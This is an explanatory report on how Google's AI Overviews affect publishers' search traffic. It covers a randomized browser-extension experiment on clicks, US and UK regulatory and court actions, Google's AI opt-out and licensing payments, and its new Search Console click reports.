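The revised paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches (19 percentage points). The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that did not trigger a summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

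The result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The April draft put the fall at 38%, and a gap that large would have occurred less than once in a thousand times if summaries had no effect. The exact size is less certain. Over two weeks, people who saw summaries made an average of 16.0 clicks on the searches that triggered them, and people who did not see summaries made 7.6 more (standard error 2.03, 95% confidence interval about 3.6 to 11.5). The loss per person was therefore about 32%, though anything from about 18% to 42% would fit the data. This is smaller than the loss per search partly because the group without summaries made slightly fewer searches.

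Links inside the summaries made up for little of the loss. They supplied about 8% of clicks, Agarwal and Sen wrote in the online publication ProMarket. For every 100 searches that triggered a summary, people made about 62 clicks when the extension hid the summary and 37 when they could see it. Only about three of those 37 clicks were on the summary's own sources. Google's weekly count of clicks from AI features would include those three but not the 25 lost.

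The effect seemed to depend on the summary's position. Removing a summary from the top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared, raised clicks by 88%, while removing one from lower down had no measurable effect. But Google chose the positions, so the searches with lower summaries may have differed in other ways. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, so the highest-ranked publishers may lose the most traffic.

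Searches for information made up 71% of the sample, and 53% of them triggered a summary. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or by people who wanted to buy something. Those searches rarely triggered a summary, so there were too few cases to rule out a loss of clicks. The overall effect of summaries on clicks was similar for men and women but larger among people over 37 and people who were comfortable with AI tools.

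### What a 40% loss means across all searches

The 40% applies only to searches that trigger a summary. Suppose people make 1,000 searches and would click 0.6 times per search without summaries, for 600 clicks in total. If 300 of the searches show a summary, those 300 would otherwise have produced 180 clicks. A 40% loss removes 72 of them, which is 12% of the original 600:

0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

This assumes that searches with a summary would otherwise get as many clicks as the rest. According to the April draft, they nearly did when the extension hid the summaries, with 0.61 clicks per search that triggered a summary and 0.66 per search that didn't. This result also weakens an objection to Pew's study, that people would have clicked much less after those searches anyway.

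A loss of 40% on 41% of searches comes to about 16% overall. The April draft shows a slightly larger fall across all searches, from 0.64 clicks per search to 0.52, or 19%. Part of that fall comes from a small difference on searches without summaries, which was probably due to chance.

The match with Chartbeat's 40% fall in publishers' visits from Google is a coincidence, since that figure covers all searches and every cause.

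People could offset the loss by searching more, as Google says they do. Participants who saw summaries made about 98 searches over two weeks, compared with 93 for those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer searches to 22 more, so a useful increase remains possible. Participants who saw summaries still made fewer clicks in total, about 51 compared with 60.

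Two weeks is also too short to show whether summaries keep people on Google who might otherwise have switched to a chatbot. If they do, websites could be keeping some visits that the experiment does not count.

### The test of click quality

Google says its AI features send websites better clicks. Reid has said that AI Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", and argued in an interview with PPC Land that a reader who only wants to skim a headline can now get what they need from the summary. If that is right, websites mostly lose visits that were worth little.

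Agarwal and Sen tested this in the June revision by comparing what people did after they clicked. If summaries mainly removed poor visits, hiding the summaries should have brought those visits back and made the average visit worse. They found no measurable difference in how often people returned to the results page, how often they left within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. They call this "at odds with the view that AIOs primarily eliminate low-engagement website visits".

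The result bears directly on Reid's claim about bounce clicks and on John Mueller's claim that people spend longer on a site when they arrive from a page with an AI Overview. It does not test Reid's claims that total clicks were stable and that quality clicks rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, because the experiment did not compare years. But it makes the claimed rise in quality clicks harder to explain. If visitors stay on the site after six in ten clicks, with or without a summary, then 100 searches that trigger a summary produce about 37 lasting visits when it is hidden and 22 when it is shown. Something else, such as more searches, would have to make up for the 15 lost visits.

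The test could still have missed a modest difference in quality. Suppose 40% of the 37 clicks made with a summary led back to Google, and 50% of the 25 extra clicks made without one did. The average without summaries would be only 44%. A large difference would have been much easier to detect. If all 25 extra clicks had led back to Google, the average would have been 64%.

*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the study's registered plan, listed time on the clicked page and bounce rates as outcomes before the researchers had any results, so they could not have chosen these measures to suit their findings. They could not see whether people bought anything, which Reid has mentioned as a sign of quality. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen suggested that Google might be measuring something like purchases, or finding differences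 in particular types of search that a study of 1,000 people is too small to detect.

### How users rated their searches

People were about equally happy with Google whether or not they saw summaries. At the end of the two weeks, both groups gave it an average of about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding information. The paper describes the differences as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning they were close to zero and had narrow margins of error.

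The survey is weaker evidence than the click data because it depends on what people remembered. Agarwal acknowledged in the podcast that a summary might make a search slightly more convenient without leaving an impression that lasted two weeks. Someone who saves ten seconds on each search may still give Google the same score. The survey also did not measure whether the answers people found were correct.

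It could detect a large change, though. People in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower than people who used Google as normal did, and ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search against 0.53. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which if anything made its click rate look higher.

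Many people left the AI Mode group, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary results back. Those who stayed may have been unusually tolerant of AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. Being forced to use AI Mode for every search also differs from choosing it for a question that suits it.

In a second experiment, Stephanie Wang and colleagues also reported that AI in search reduced visits to publishers and brought no improvement for users. Lazuk (2026) discussed the experiment in *Examining New Research* soon after its publication in August.

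### Limits of the experiment

The participants were Americans who take part in paid research and were willing to install tracking software. None of the results come from phones, where a summary can fill most of the screen. Summaries might reduce clicks more there, but phone users may also ask different questions and click less to begin with.

The 40% is an average across all outside websites. Agarwal and Sen do not give a separate estimate for newspapers, and Sen said the sample was too small to study many subgroups reliably.

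The comparison may also overstate how much publishers have lost since AI Overviews launched. When the extension removed a summary, it did not restore a featured snippet that Google might once have shown instead. Some people in the group without summaries therefore saw fewer ready-made answers than Google offered before 2024.

Since February, Google has made links in summaries more prominent, which could raise clicks, and has connected AI Overviews more closely to AI Mode, which could lower them. On-Page.ai's *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* describes a test in which some summaries expanded automatically and pushed ordinary results further down the page. Sen thought the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past summaries, or grow if Google search becomes more like AI Mode.

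### Google's response

Google does not appear to have answered the experiment publicly. Google had dismissed Pew's study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported in 2025. The complaint about skewed queries is weaker against this experiment, because random assignment gave both groups similar searches and participants typed them during ordinary browsing. Google could still object that paid volunteers on desktop computers do not represent its users.

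Google could answer that objection by publishing the results of its own randomized experiment. Sen said the researchers would take into account any data Google provided, but had not seen any.

### Courtney Radsch's reading

Radsch, who commented on the paper at an academic webinar, directs the Center for Media & Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In her November article, she argues for stronger action against Google. She reports the main figures accurately and states that the 40% applies to searches with a summary. She also correctly says that the experiment supports Pew's finding with a much stronger method.

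Some of Radsch's conclusions go further than the evidence. The headline says that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing", whereas Agarwal and Sen found no improvement that their survey could measure. She also treats the equal length of website visits as a sign that summaries do not help users. But that measure leaves out the users most likely to have benefited, those who got an answer from the summary and never clicked. Her suggestion that the losses would be worse on phones is reasonable, but Agarwal and Sen did not test it.

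Radsch presents the experiment as the evidence that Judge Mehta lacked in September 2025, when he declined to order Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI products. The experiment shows that summaries divert visits from websites, which could matter to a court or regulator. But Agarwal and Sen write that their study does not establish an antitrust violation, because it does not address how to define the market or whether Google unlawfully excluded competitors.

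## The opt-out and payments Google offered publishers

In June 2026 Google began testing a setting that takes a website out of its AI summaries but leaves it in ordinary search results, and by September every site owner could use it. A site that opts out on its own loses its links in the summaries, but Google still writes them. Google is also paying some publishers for their content, but it has reportedly threatened to withhold licensing deals from those that opt out. Publishers have not won anything better through lawsuits so far. A US judge dismissed three of them in 2026 without deciding how much traffic the summaries take.

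### How the opt-out works

The opt-out is a setting in Search Console, and sites are included by default. An owner who opts out removes the site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and cannot opt out of only some of them. Google then stops linking to the site in those features and stops using its pages to write the answers.

In its June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google warned that sites that opt out "will not receive traffic or impressions" from the AI features. It also promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. 9to5Google reported that excluded sites stay in ordinary results and in the regular Discover feed.

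The setting does not cover model training or the Gemini app, which publishers still have to block separately with Google-Extended. Google may also keep using an excluded site's pages to help its search systems understand language, according to PPC Land's account of the company's help pages.

Opting out also does not keep a publisher's reporting out of the summaries if other sites have repeated it. Google acknowledges on its help pages that content from other sites may look similar to the excluded material. If a newspaper breaks a story and ten websites rewrite it, an AI Overview can still summarize the story and link to the rewrites.

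A change to the setting usually takes effect within one or two days. The rules PPC Land reports seem to let owners control parts of a site separately, although PPC Land calls the setting a domain-level control. Search Console lets an owner register part of a site as a separate "property", which follows the larger site's setting unless someone changes it. A newspaper could therefore exclude its news section and leave its recipes in. *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October Google added a notice to the settings page about such exceptions. Owners cannot yet exclude single articles.

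### From the UK test to worldwide release

At a London publishing conference on February 11, 2026, a senior Google executive called this kind of opt-out a huge engineering challenge. On March 18 Google told the CMA that it was developing one, and on June 3 it began testing the setting with some site owners in the UK. The CMA imposed its new rules on Google the same day.

MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) still described the control as a test on July 21, the day the Journal's article appeared. Google completed the worldwide release about six weeks later, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026), dated September 1. The release gave American publishers the choice they had lacked when Google told the Journal it offered "clear controls".

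The first test came less than four months after the executive's remark. The CMA inferred from Google's March announcement that the work was unlikely to be very burdensome. But Google has not yet built the page-by-page version, so some of the difficulty was probably real.

### What the US courts decided

The pressure that produced the opt-out came mainly from the UK. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta had found that Google monopolized general search, in a case brought by the Department of Justice. Fortune (2025) reported that he ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025, and did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also declined to order an AI opt-out for publishers because the court had too little evidence from them.

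Publishers' own antitrust suits then failed before the same judge. On March 20, 2026, Mehta dismissed the Arkansas newspapers' proposed class action, in which Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers were the named plaintiffs. Mehta ruled that they lacked standing because they had not shown that they took part in the market they accused Google of restraining, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026). He also found that they had sued too late on some claims.

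The newspapers had accused Google of tying, which means forcing customers who want one product to take another. Mehta said they were instead describing the "sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another", Press Gazette reported. A tying claim also requires two separate products, and he accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews are not separate.

Penske Media and Chegg had a theory closer to Mehta's description. They alleged "reciprocal dealing", in which a company makes customers supply something in return for its services. They said Google made publishers supply content for AI Overviews in order to appear in search, as Columbia Journalism Review explains. Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. He found that their claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026).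 *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) adds that the companies had not shown that the products were separate and had defined the market too vaguely to support a claim of attempted monopolization. Mehta did not rule on their state-law claims.

The missing agreement is awkward for publishers in general, because most of them let Googlebot in without ever signing anything.

None of these rulings settled whether AI summaries reduce traffic. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage, a judge considers whether the alleged facts would break the law if true, and does not weigh evidence for them. Mehta wrote that the harm to publishers "may very well be" a result of stifled competition in search, according to the Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now*. He called the newspapers' traffic chart unreliable because it left out visits through apps, but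 they had used it to estimate shares of the online news market, not clicks lost to AI (MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google*).

Daryl Lim, a law professor, said the March ruling was based on defects in how the newspapers had framed their case and did not reject the theory that Google had harmed them (Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*). Lim thought Penske's different theory might do better, but it did not.

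### What the CMA required

Unlike the American plaintiffs, the UK regulator does not have to prove an antitrust violation. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which is enough to let it impose proportionate rules on the company. Its June decision requires Google to give publishers effective controls, explain how it uses their content, and credit them clearly in AI answers. Most of the decision took effect on December 3, 2026.

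The CMA wrote several protections into the rules:

- **Ranking.** Google may not lower an excluded site's position in ordinary results or display it differently there. After publishers raised the possibility of retaliation in other countries, the regulator added a provision against that too.
- **Training.** Publishers must be able to withhold content from training, including later adjustments to the models that write AI summaries. Google does not have to remove anything that a model has already learned from.
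- **Other routes to the same content.** Google may not get around an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to copy the site. It may still use open-source datasets that contain the pages, which several publishers called a loophole.
- **Single pages.** Google has until March 3, 2027, to let publishers exclude individual pages from AI answers.

Google had resisted page-level control, arguing that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly and that users would get an inconsistent service. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be necessary. It expected page-level control to help publishers able to withdraw only some of their work. A newspaper might, for instance, exclude its investigations but leave its television listings in.

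The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers shown to people in the UK. Google released the setting worldwide, which went further than the CMA could require. The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content in AI since December 2025.

### The single setting for all AI features

Many publishers wanted separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association told the CMA that a publisher might feel it had to appear in AI Overviews because they are so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. A site excluded from an AI Overview can still get clicks from the ordinary results below it, but AI Mode has few ordinary results.

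Google replied that Search is one integrated product, much as it had when publishers asked for separate click figures. This is a weak reason for denying publishers the choice, because Google itself connected the two features.

The CMA accepted that separate settings could work, but thought they might make the controls too complicated and saw no evidence that publishers needed them. It can revisit the decision, and it has promised to watch the changes to Search that Google announced in May.

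### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

Top Stories is a row of news articles that Google has long shown among its ordinary results. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that by late July 2026 Google was also placing these rows inside AI Overviews. A news site that opts out of AI Overviews may therefore lose its place in any Top Stories row that appears inside one.

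Google's promise not to penalize excluded sites and the CMA's protection for ordinary listings both apply only outside the AI features. If Google moves more of its established search features into AI Overviews, publishers that opt out will lose more visibility even though the setting has not changed, and neither safeguard will cover that loss.

The possible loss is hard to estimate. It depends on how often Top Stories appears inside an AI Overview and whether the same page also shows Top Stories in its usual place.

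### The risk of opting out alone

If one publisher opts out, Google can still write the summary from other sites. Agarwal and Sen's figures give a rough idea of the consequences. There were 62 clicks per 100 searches with the summary hidden and 37 with it shown, about three of them on the summary's sources. A newspaper that got a tenth of each kind of click would get about 6.2 clicks per 100 searches with the summary hidden, 3.7 with it shown, and 3.4 if the newspaper opted out and the summary still appeared.

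| What publishers do | Newspaper's clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays in | 3.7 |
| Only this newspaper opts out | 3.4 |
| So many opt out that Google shows no summary | 6.2 |

If the newspaper opts out alone, it loses 8% of its clicks from these searches. If enough others opted out too, it would gain 68%. Each publisher is therefore better off waiting for the rest, even if all of them would benefit from opting out together.

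By the same arithmetic, opting out alone would not be a disaster for a typical site, because most of its clicks already come from ordinary results. The loss could be larger for a site that summaries cite often, or one that readers first notice in an AI answer and visit later. The example also leaves out AI Mode.

The CMA hopes the opt-out will strengthen publishers when they negotiate with Google. It gave all publishers the same choice partly so that a site that opted out would not lose traffic to rivals that could not, but rivals can still choose to stay in. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for publishers to opt out in practice.

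The regulator's reasoning also suggests that a publisher may have little bargaining power. The regulator expected that withdrawals from training would not significantly damage the quality of Google's models, partly because Google already has such a large index. If Google's answers are nearly as good without a publisher, Google has less reason to pay that publisher to come back. Exclusive reporting is harder to replace, at least until other sites repeat it.

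### Who has used the opt-out

No large publisher appears to have announced that it has opted out, and none has published test results. At a Press Gazette conference in London on June 30, a panel that included executives from the Daily Mail and The Economist told publishers it would be a "travesty" if nobody used the new opt-out control (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). By the autumn, the Daily Mail was still waiting for click data.

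A publisher could test the opt-out on one section of its site and compare that section's traffic with a similar section's. The comparison would measure only the traffic lost by opting out alone, since Google would still summarize the subject from other sources.

Better information about how many sites have opted out may come through the CMA. Google must report on publishers' use of the controls every six months in the first year, and the regulator expects Google to publish at least a summary. Low use would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that publishers value their links in AI summaries or that they are afraid to be the first to opt out.

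### The News AI pilot

Google's larger payment programme is a licensing pilot called News AI. In December 2025, Google described it as a way to test new features in Google News, including AI-written overviews of articles. Abu-Fadel reports that about 400 publishers now take part, including The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times.

The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported in June that Google was asking participants for broad rights to use their content in return, possibly including the right to train AI models on it. Google plans to end the older programme that has paid publishers an annual fee for featuring their articles in Google News, so those that refuse to join the new one will eventually lose that fee, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). A Google spokesperson replied that the company was expanding its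 partnerships as people's news preferences changed, and working with publishers "to explore how AI can drive more engaged audiences".

For a publisher that already receives the Google News fee, the pilot partly replaces money it stands to lose. Some of the 400 participants may not consider it a good deal.

The pilot may also discourage publishers from opting out. Tobitt writes that Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they leave AI Overviews. If so, a publisher that left would lose its licence fee as well as its links, and for some the fee could matter more.

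It is unclear whether the UK rules allow such a condition. One of the legal powers behind them lets the CMA stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside ordinary search. But the safeguards in the June decision cover rankings, display and the copying of content, and the decision does not discuss licence deals that require a publisher to stay opted in.

### Payment for use in AI answers

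Google is separately testing payments to websites whose content "contributes significantly" to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the test to Digiday. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, not all of them news organizations. Those who join see their monthly earnings in a new Search Console panel.

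The panel does not show how Google calculates the earnings, so a publisher cannot tell whether a low payment means that Google used little of its work or that Google pays little for each use. One executive called the calculation "quite black box", and another person said the early payments were small compared with advertising revenue.

Google had previously argued against a proposed rule on crediting sources, telling the CMA that it was hard to decide which sources make a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA dropped the phrase, partly because of the technical difficulty. Google now seems to pay publishers by a very similar standard. An estimate that is too rough for a legal duty may still be good enough for dividing payments, but publishers have reason to ask how Google makes it.

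One executive also worried that accepting the money could weaken a publisher in later negotiations, because Google could point to the test as proof that it had already paid. That risk is greater while the payments are small, since they could become the starting point for a permanent price.

The CMA has not set payment terms, although some publishers asked it to speed up its work on them. It told a parliamentary committee that it would monitor what publishers receive and was ready to consider further measures, "including work on payment for content", if the current rules did not produce a fair exchange (CMA).

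### Whether paying publishers concedes a loss of traffic

Publishers can reasonably see the payments as an admission that the visits they get from AI summaries are not a fair return for their articles. Google has long pointed to those visits when answering complaints about the summaries, but if they were a fair return, it would have little need to offer money as well. The payment test also pays sites for helping to produce an answer, apparently whether or not anyone clicks through, and publishers are complaining about the answers that get no clicks.

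Google explains the payments differently. In a June policy paper on AI regulation, it said it was testing partnerships with websites that improve the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers, according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026). The policy paper also defends training on public web pages as legal. Google has also paid for content in other ways, and said in December 2025 that it had formed commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers over the previous few years. A company might pay for articles to secure a supply of current information, avoid lawsuits or satisfy a regulator, even if publishers had lost no visits.

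Google's interpretation is stronger on the question of traffic, because nothing it has disclosed connects the payments to lost clicks. Neither their existence nor their size is evidence of how many visits publishers have lost. But the payments weaken the idea that links alone are enough compensation, because Google now accepts that at least some websites should also be paid when it uses their work to answer a question.

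## The click reports Google released in December 2026

On December 1, 2026, two days before a UK deadline, Google began telling website owners how many clicks they get from its AI summaries. Its earlier reports had shown only how often people saw a site's links there. Google says that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. A site in that half can still be losing readers, because the rate doesn't measure how many more people would have visited without a summary.

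### From impressions to clicks

Google launched the reports on June 3 for a limited group of sites. One covers AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search, and the other covers AI features in Discover. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), site owners could see their impressions by page, country and date, and in the Search report also by device.

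The reports reached sites worldwide on August 31, except those with too few AI impressions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. On October 2, Digital Matters' *Google's Generative AI Performance Report Shows Impressions, Not Clicks* (2026) noted that the reports showed publishers how often people saw their links, but still omitted data such as clicks, click-through rates, search queries and a link's position within a summary.

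Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google said on November 2 it had nothing to announce about further data. Four weeks later, Google added clicks and click-through rates for sites everywhere. It also announced "query groups", which sort searches into topics. Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google said it could not show individual searches for privacy reasons, because so many of them are unique.

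The new figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google told the CMA that separate figures would be too volatile to compare over time, but the CMA removed part of that explanation from its published decision.

### How Google counts an AI impression

In the AI reports, a link behind a button counts as an impression only once the searcher opens it, as John Mueller confirmed in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted*. This rule can make the click-through rate look high. Suppose an AI Overview uses a newspaper's article in 1,000 searches, 200 people open the list of sources and see the newspaper's link, and six of them click it. Google would report a rate of 3%, although only 0.6% of the searches led to a visit. Some links elsewhere on the page count as impressions even if the searcher never scrolls to them.

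If a summary links to two pages from the same site, the chart at the top of the report counts one impression, but the table of pages below it counts one for each page. The table also shows at most 1,000 rows, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, so a newspaper with a large archive cannot see all its articles at once.

In AI Mode, each follow-up question counts as a new search. A reader who sees a newspaper's link in three answers in a row and clicks it once can produce three impressions and one click. The combined click-through rate could therefore fall because people are using AI Mode more, even if they click just as often in AI Overviews. Google's figure for Search overall mixes AI impressions with ordinary ones, though Search Engine Journal warned site owners not to add the two together or calculate a single rate from both.

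### The UK deadline

The CMA gave Google until December 3 to supply impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features, separately from the rest of Search. These figures should let publishers make an informed choice about the AI opt-out, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) allows Google to combine the figures for its AI features. The CMA also requires labels for individual visits from AI features.

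The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group had asked for figures showing how the AI features affect traffic compared with traditional search, but the CMA decided that its original list was enough. Publishers therefore received a count of visits from AI summaries, without an estimate of how many visits the summaries cause them to lose.

### Why publishers waited for the figures

Chris Dicker, the chief executive of Candr Media, which owns Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until they know how much traffic is at stake. He expected the figures just before Black Friday, when an experiment is riskiest for a product review site. Google released them four days after Black Friday.

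Abu-Fadel reports that Carly Steven, the Daily Mail's director of ecommerce and commercial editorial, gave this reason for caution: "It does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are." A publisher that values being seen might stay in the AI features even if few people click. Josh Muncke of The Economist said his team had not tested the opt-out and wanted to make more "data-driven calls".

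At least one site opted out of the AI features without waiting, to see how many clicks it would lose. It estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. The site may also have gained clicks on its ordinary listings after opting out, in which case its net loss was less than 21%.

The same problem affects anyone using the new reports to make this decision. Wilson-Beales advises publishers to add up their AI clicks from Search and Discover, but to treat the total as the traffic at risk, not a forecast of the loss. Some of those readers would find the site through ordinary results instead.

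### Ziff Davis's AI impressions

When Ziff Davis reported its 37% fall in Google visits in November, it also pointed to the AI report in Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Vivek Shah compared the company's clicks with its AI impressions. Google had not yet released data on AI clicks, so he must have used another count, such as the company's total clicks from Search.

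A comparison like this can show that Google often displays a publisher's links in AI answers while sending the publisher fewer readers than before, but it can't show that the summaries caused the fall. The ratio of clicks to AI impressions also changes whenever Google adds summaries to more searches. If a site's Google clicks stay at 1 million while its AI impressions rise from 10 million to 20 million, its clicks per AI impression halve, even though it has lost no visitors.

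With the December figures, Ziff Davis can work out what share of its Google clicks comes from AI features and whether that share is growing. It still cannot tell how many people would have visited CNET if they had not read a summary first.

### Google's claim about half of sites

Google made its claim about click-through rates in the same announcement in which it repeated its figure of billions of clicks a week. The claim covers only sites that get AI impressions every day. If half of them have a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall, the other half have the same rate or a lower one. The claim does not include the size of the differences.

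It also counts every site equally, so a small blog has the same weight as a national newspaper. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Barry Schwartz (2026) collected figures from ten sites, which together had about 165 million AI impressions and 250,000 clicks, a rate of 0.15%. One site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. The other nine had a combined rate of about 0.66%. Individual sites' rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Many sites can therefore have respectable rates while most AI impressions produce hardly any clicks.

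Search overall is also a low baseline, because it includes links far down the page that few people click. More importantly, AI summaries can lower that baseline by taking clicks from ordinary results.

Suppose a site's link appears in 10,000 searches and gets 500 clicks. Google then adds a summary to half of those searches, and the site loses 40% of its clicks from the searches with summaries, about the average loss in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The site's link is visible in 400 of the summaries. In the table, each search counts as one overall impression.

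| | Before summaries | After summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from searches without a summary | 500 | 250 |
| Clicks on ordinary links beside a summary | – | 130 |
| Clicks on links in a summary | – | 20 |
| Total clicks | 500 | 400 |
| Overall click-through rate | 5% | 4% |
| AI click-through rate (20 clicks from 400 impressions) | – | 5% |

This site would belong to the half that Google describes favourably, because its AI click rate of 5% is higher than its overall rate of 4%. It has also lost a fifth of its visitors from Google. The click rate on its AI links is no higher than the rate on its ordinary links used to be, and it exceeds the overall rate only because the summaries lowered the overall rate.

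The claim can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a site used to rank too low for anyone to find it, and AI Overviews now show its link 10,000 times and bring it 50 clicks. Its click rate in AI Overviews, 0.5%, may be well below its overall rate, which would put it in the other half even though it has gained 50 visits. This could happen fairly often, since Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results.

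### What site owners found in the first days

Wilson-Beales found that Google's claim did not hold for most of the sites he checked. He cautioned that the sites were not a fair sample of the web and that he was not saying Google was wrong. On the typical site, AI features supplied a noticeable minority of the clicks from web search.

AI impressions in Search rose for every site between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates in the AI features fell for most of them. AI clicks may still have grown. For example, if impressions double and the rate falls by 30%, clicks rise by 40%.

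Other early results were mixed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a separate report on ten sites, in which AI Overviews and AI Mode together had less than half the click-through rate of web search. But Schwartz found that his own site, Search Engine Roundtable, had a rate of 0.7% in the AI features and 0.4% in Search overall. In his poll of other site owners and search marketers, more reported a higher rate in Search overall than in the AI features, but not by a large margin. The poll results are roughly consistent with Google's claim, though the respondents were not a random sample either.

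The gap between impressions and clicks was wider in Discover. On most of the publishers' sites that Wilson-Beales examined, AI features accounted for a large share of Discover impressions but a much smaller share of clicks. Readers may have learned enough from the summaries to skip the articles, or Google may have summarized stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway. The report does not contain the data needed to tell these explanations apart.

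Wilson-Beales also looked at the pages with the most AI clicks on two sites and found that newer articles had higher AI click-through rates than older ones. Newer articles on those sites also did better in Search as a whole, so the pattern may have little to do with AI.

The biggest uncertainty for news publishers is whether clicks on headlines in the Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews count as AI clicks, which Google does not say in its help pages. If they do, readers who clicked ordinary headline links could appear in a newspaper's report as readers from AI answers. Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers search for the topics of ten stories with high AI click-through rates while the stories are still current, and save screenshots of where their links appear.
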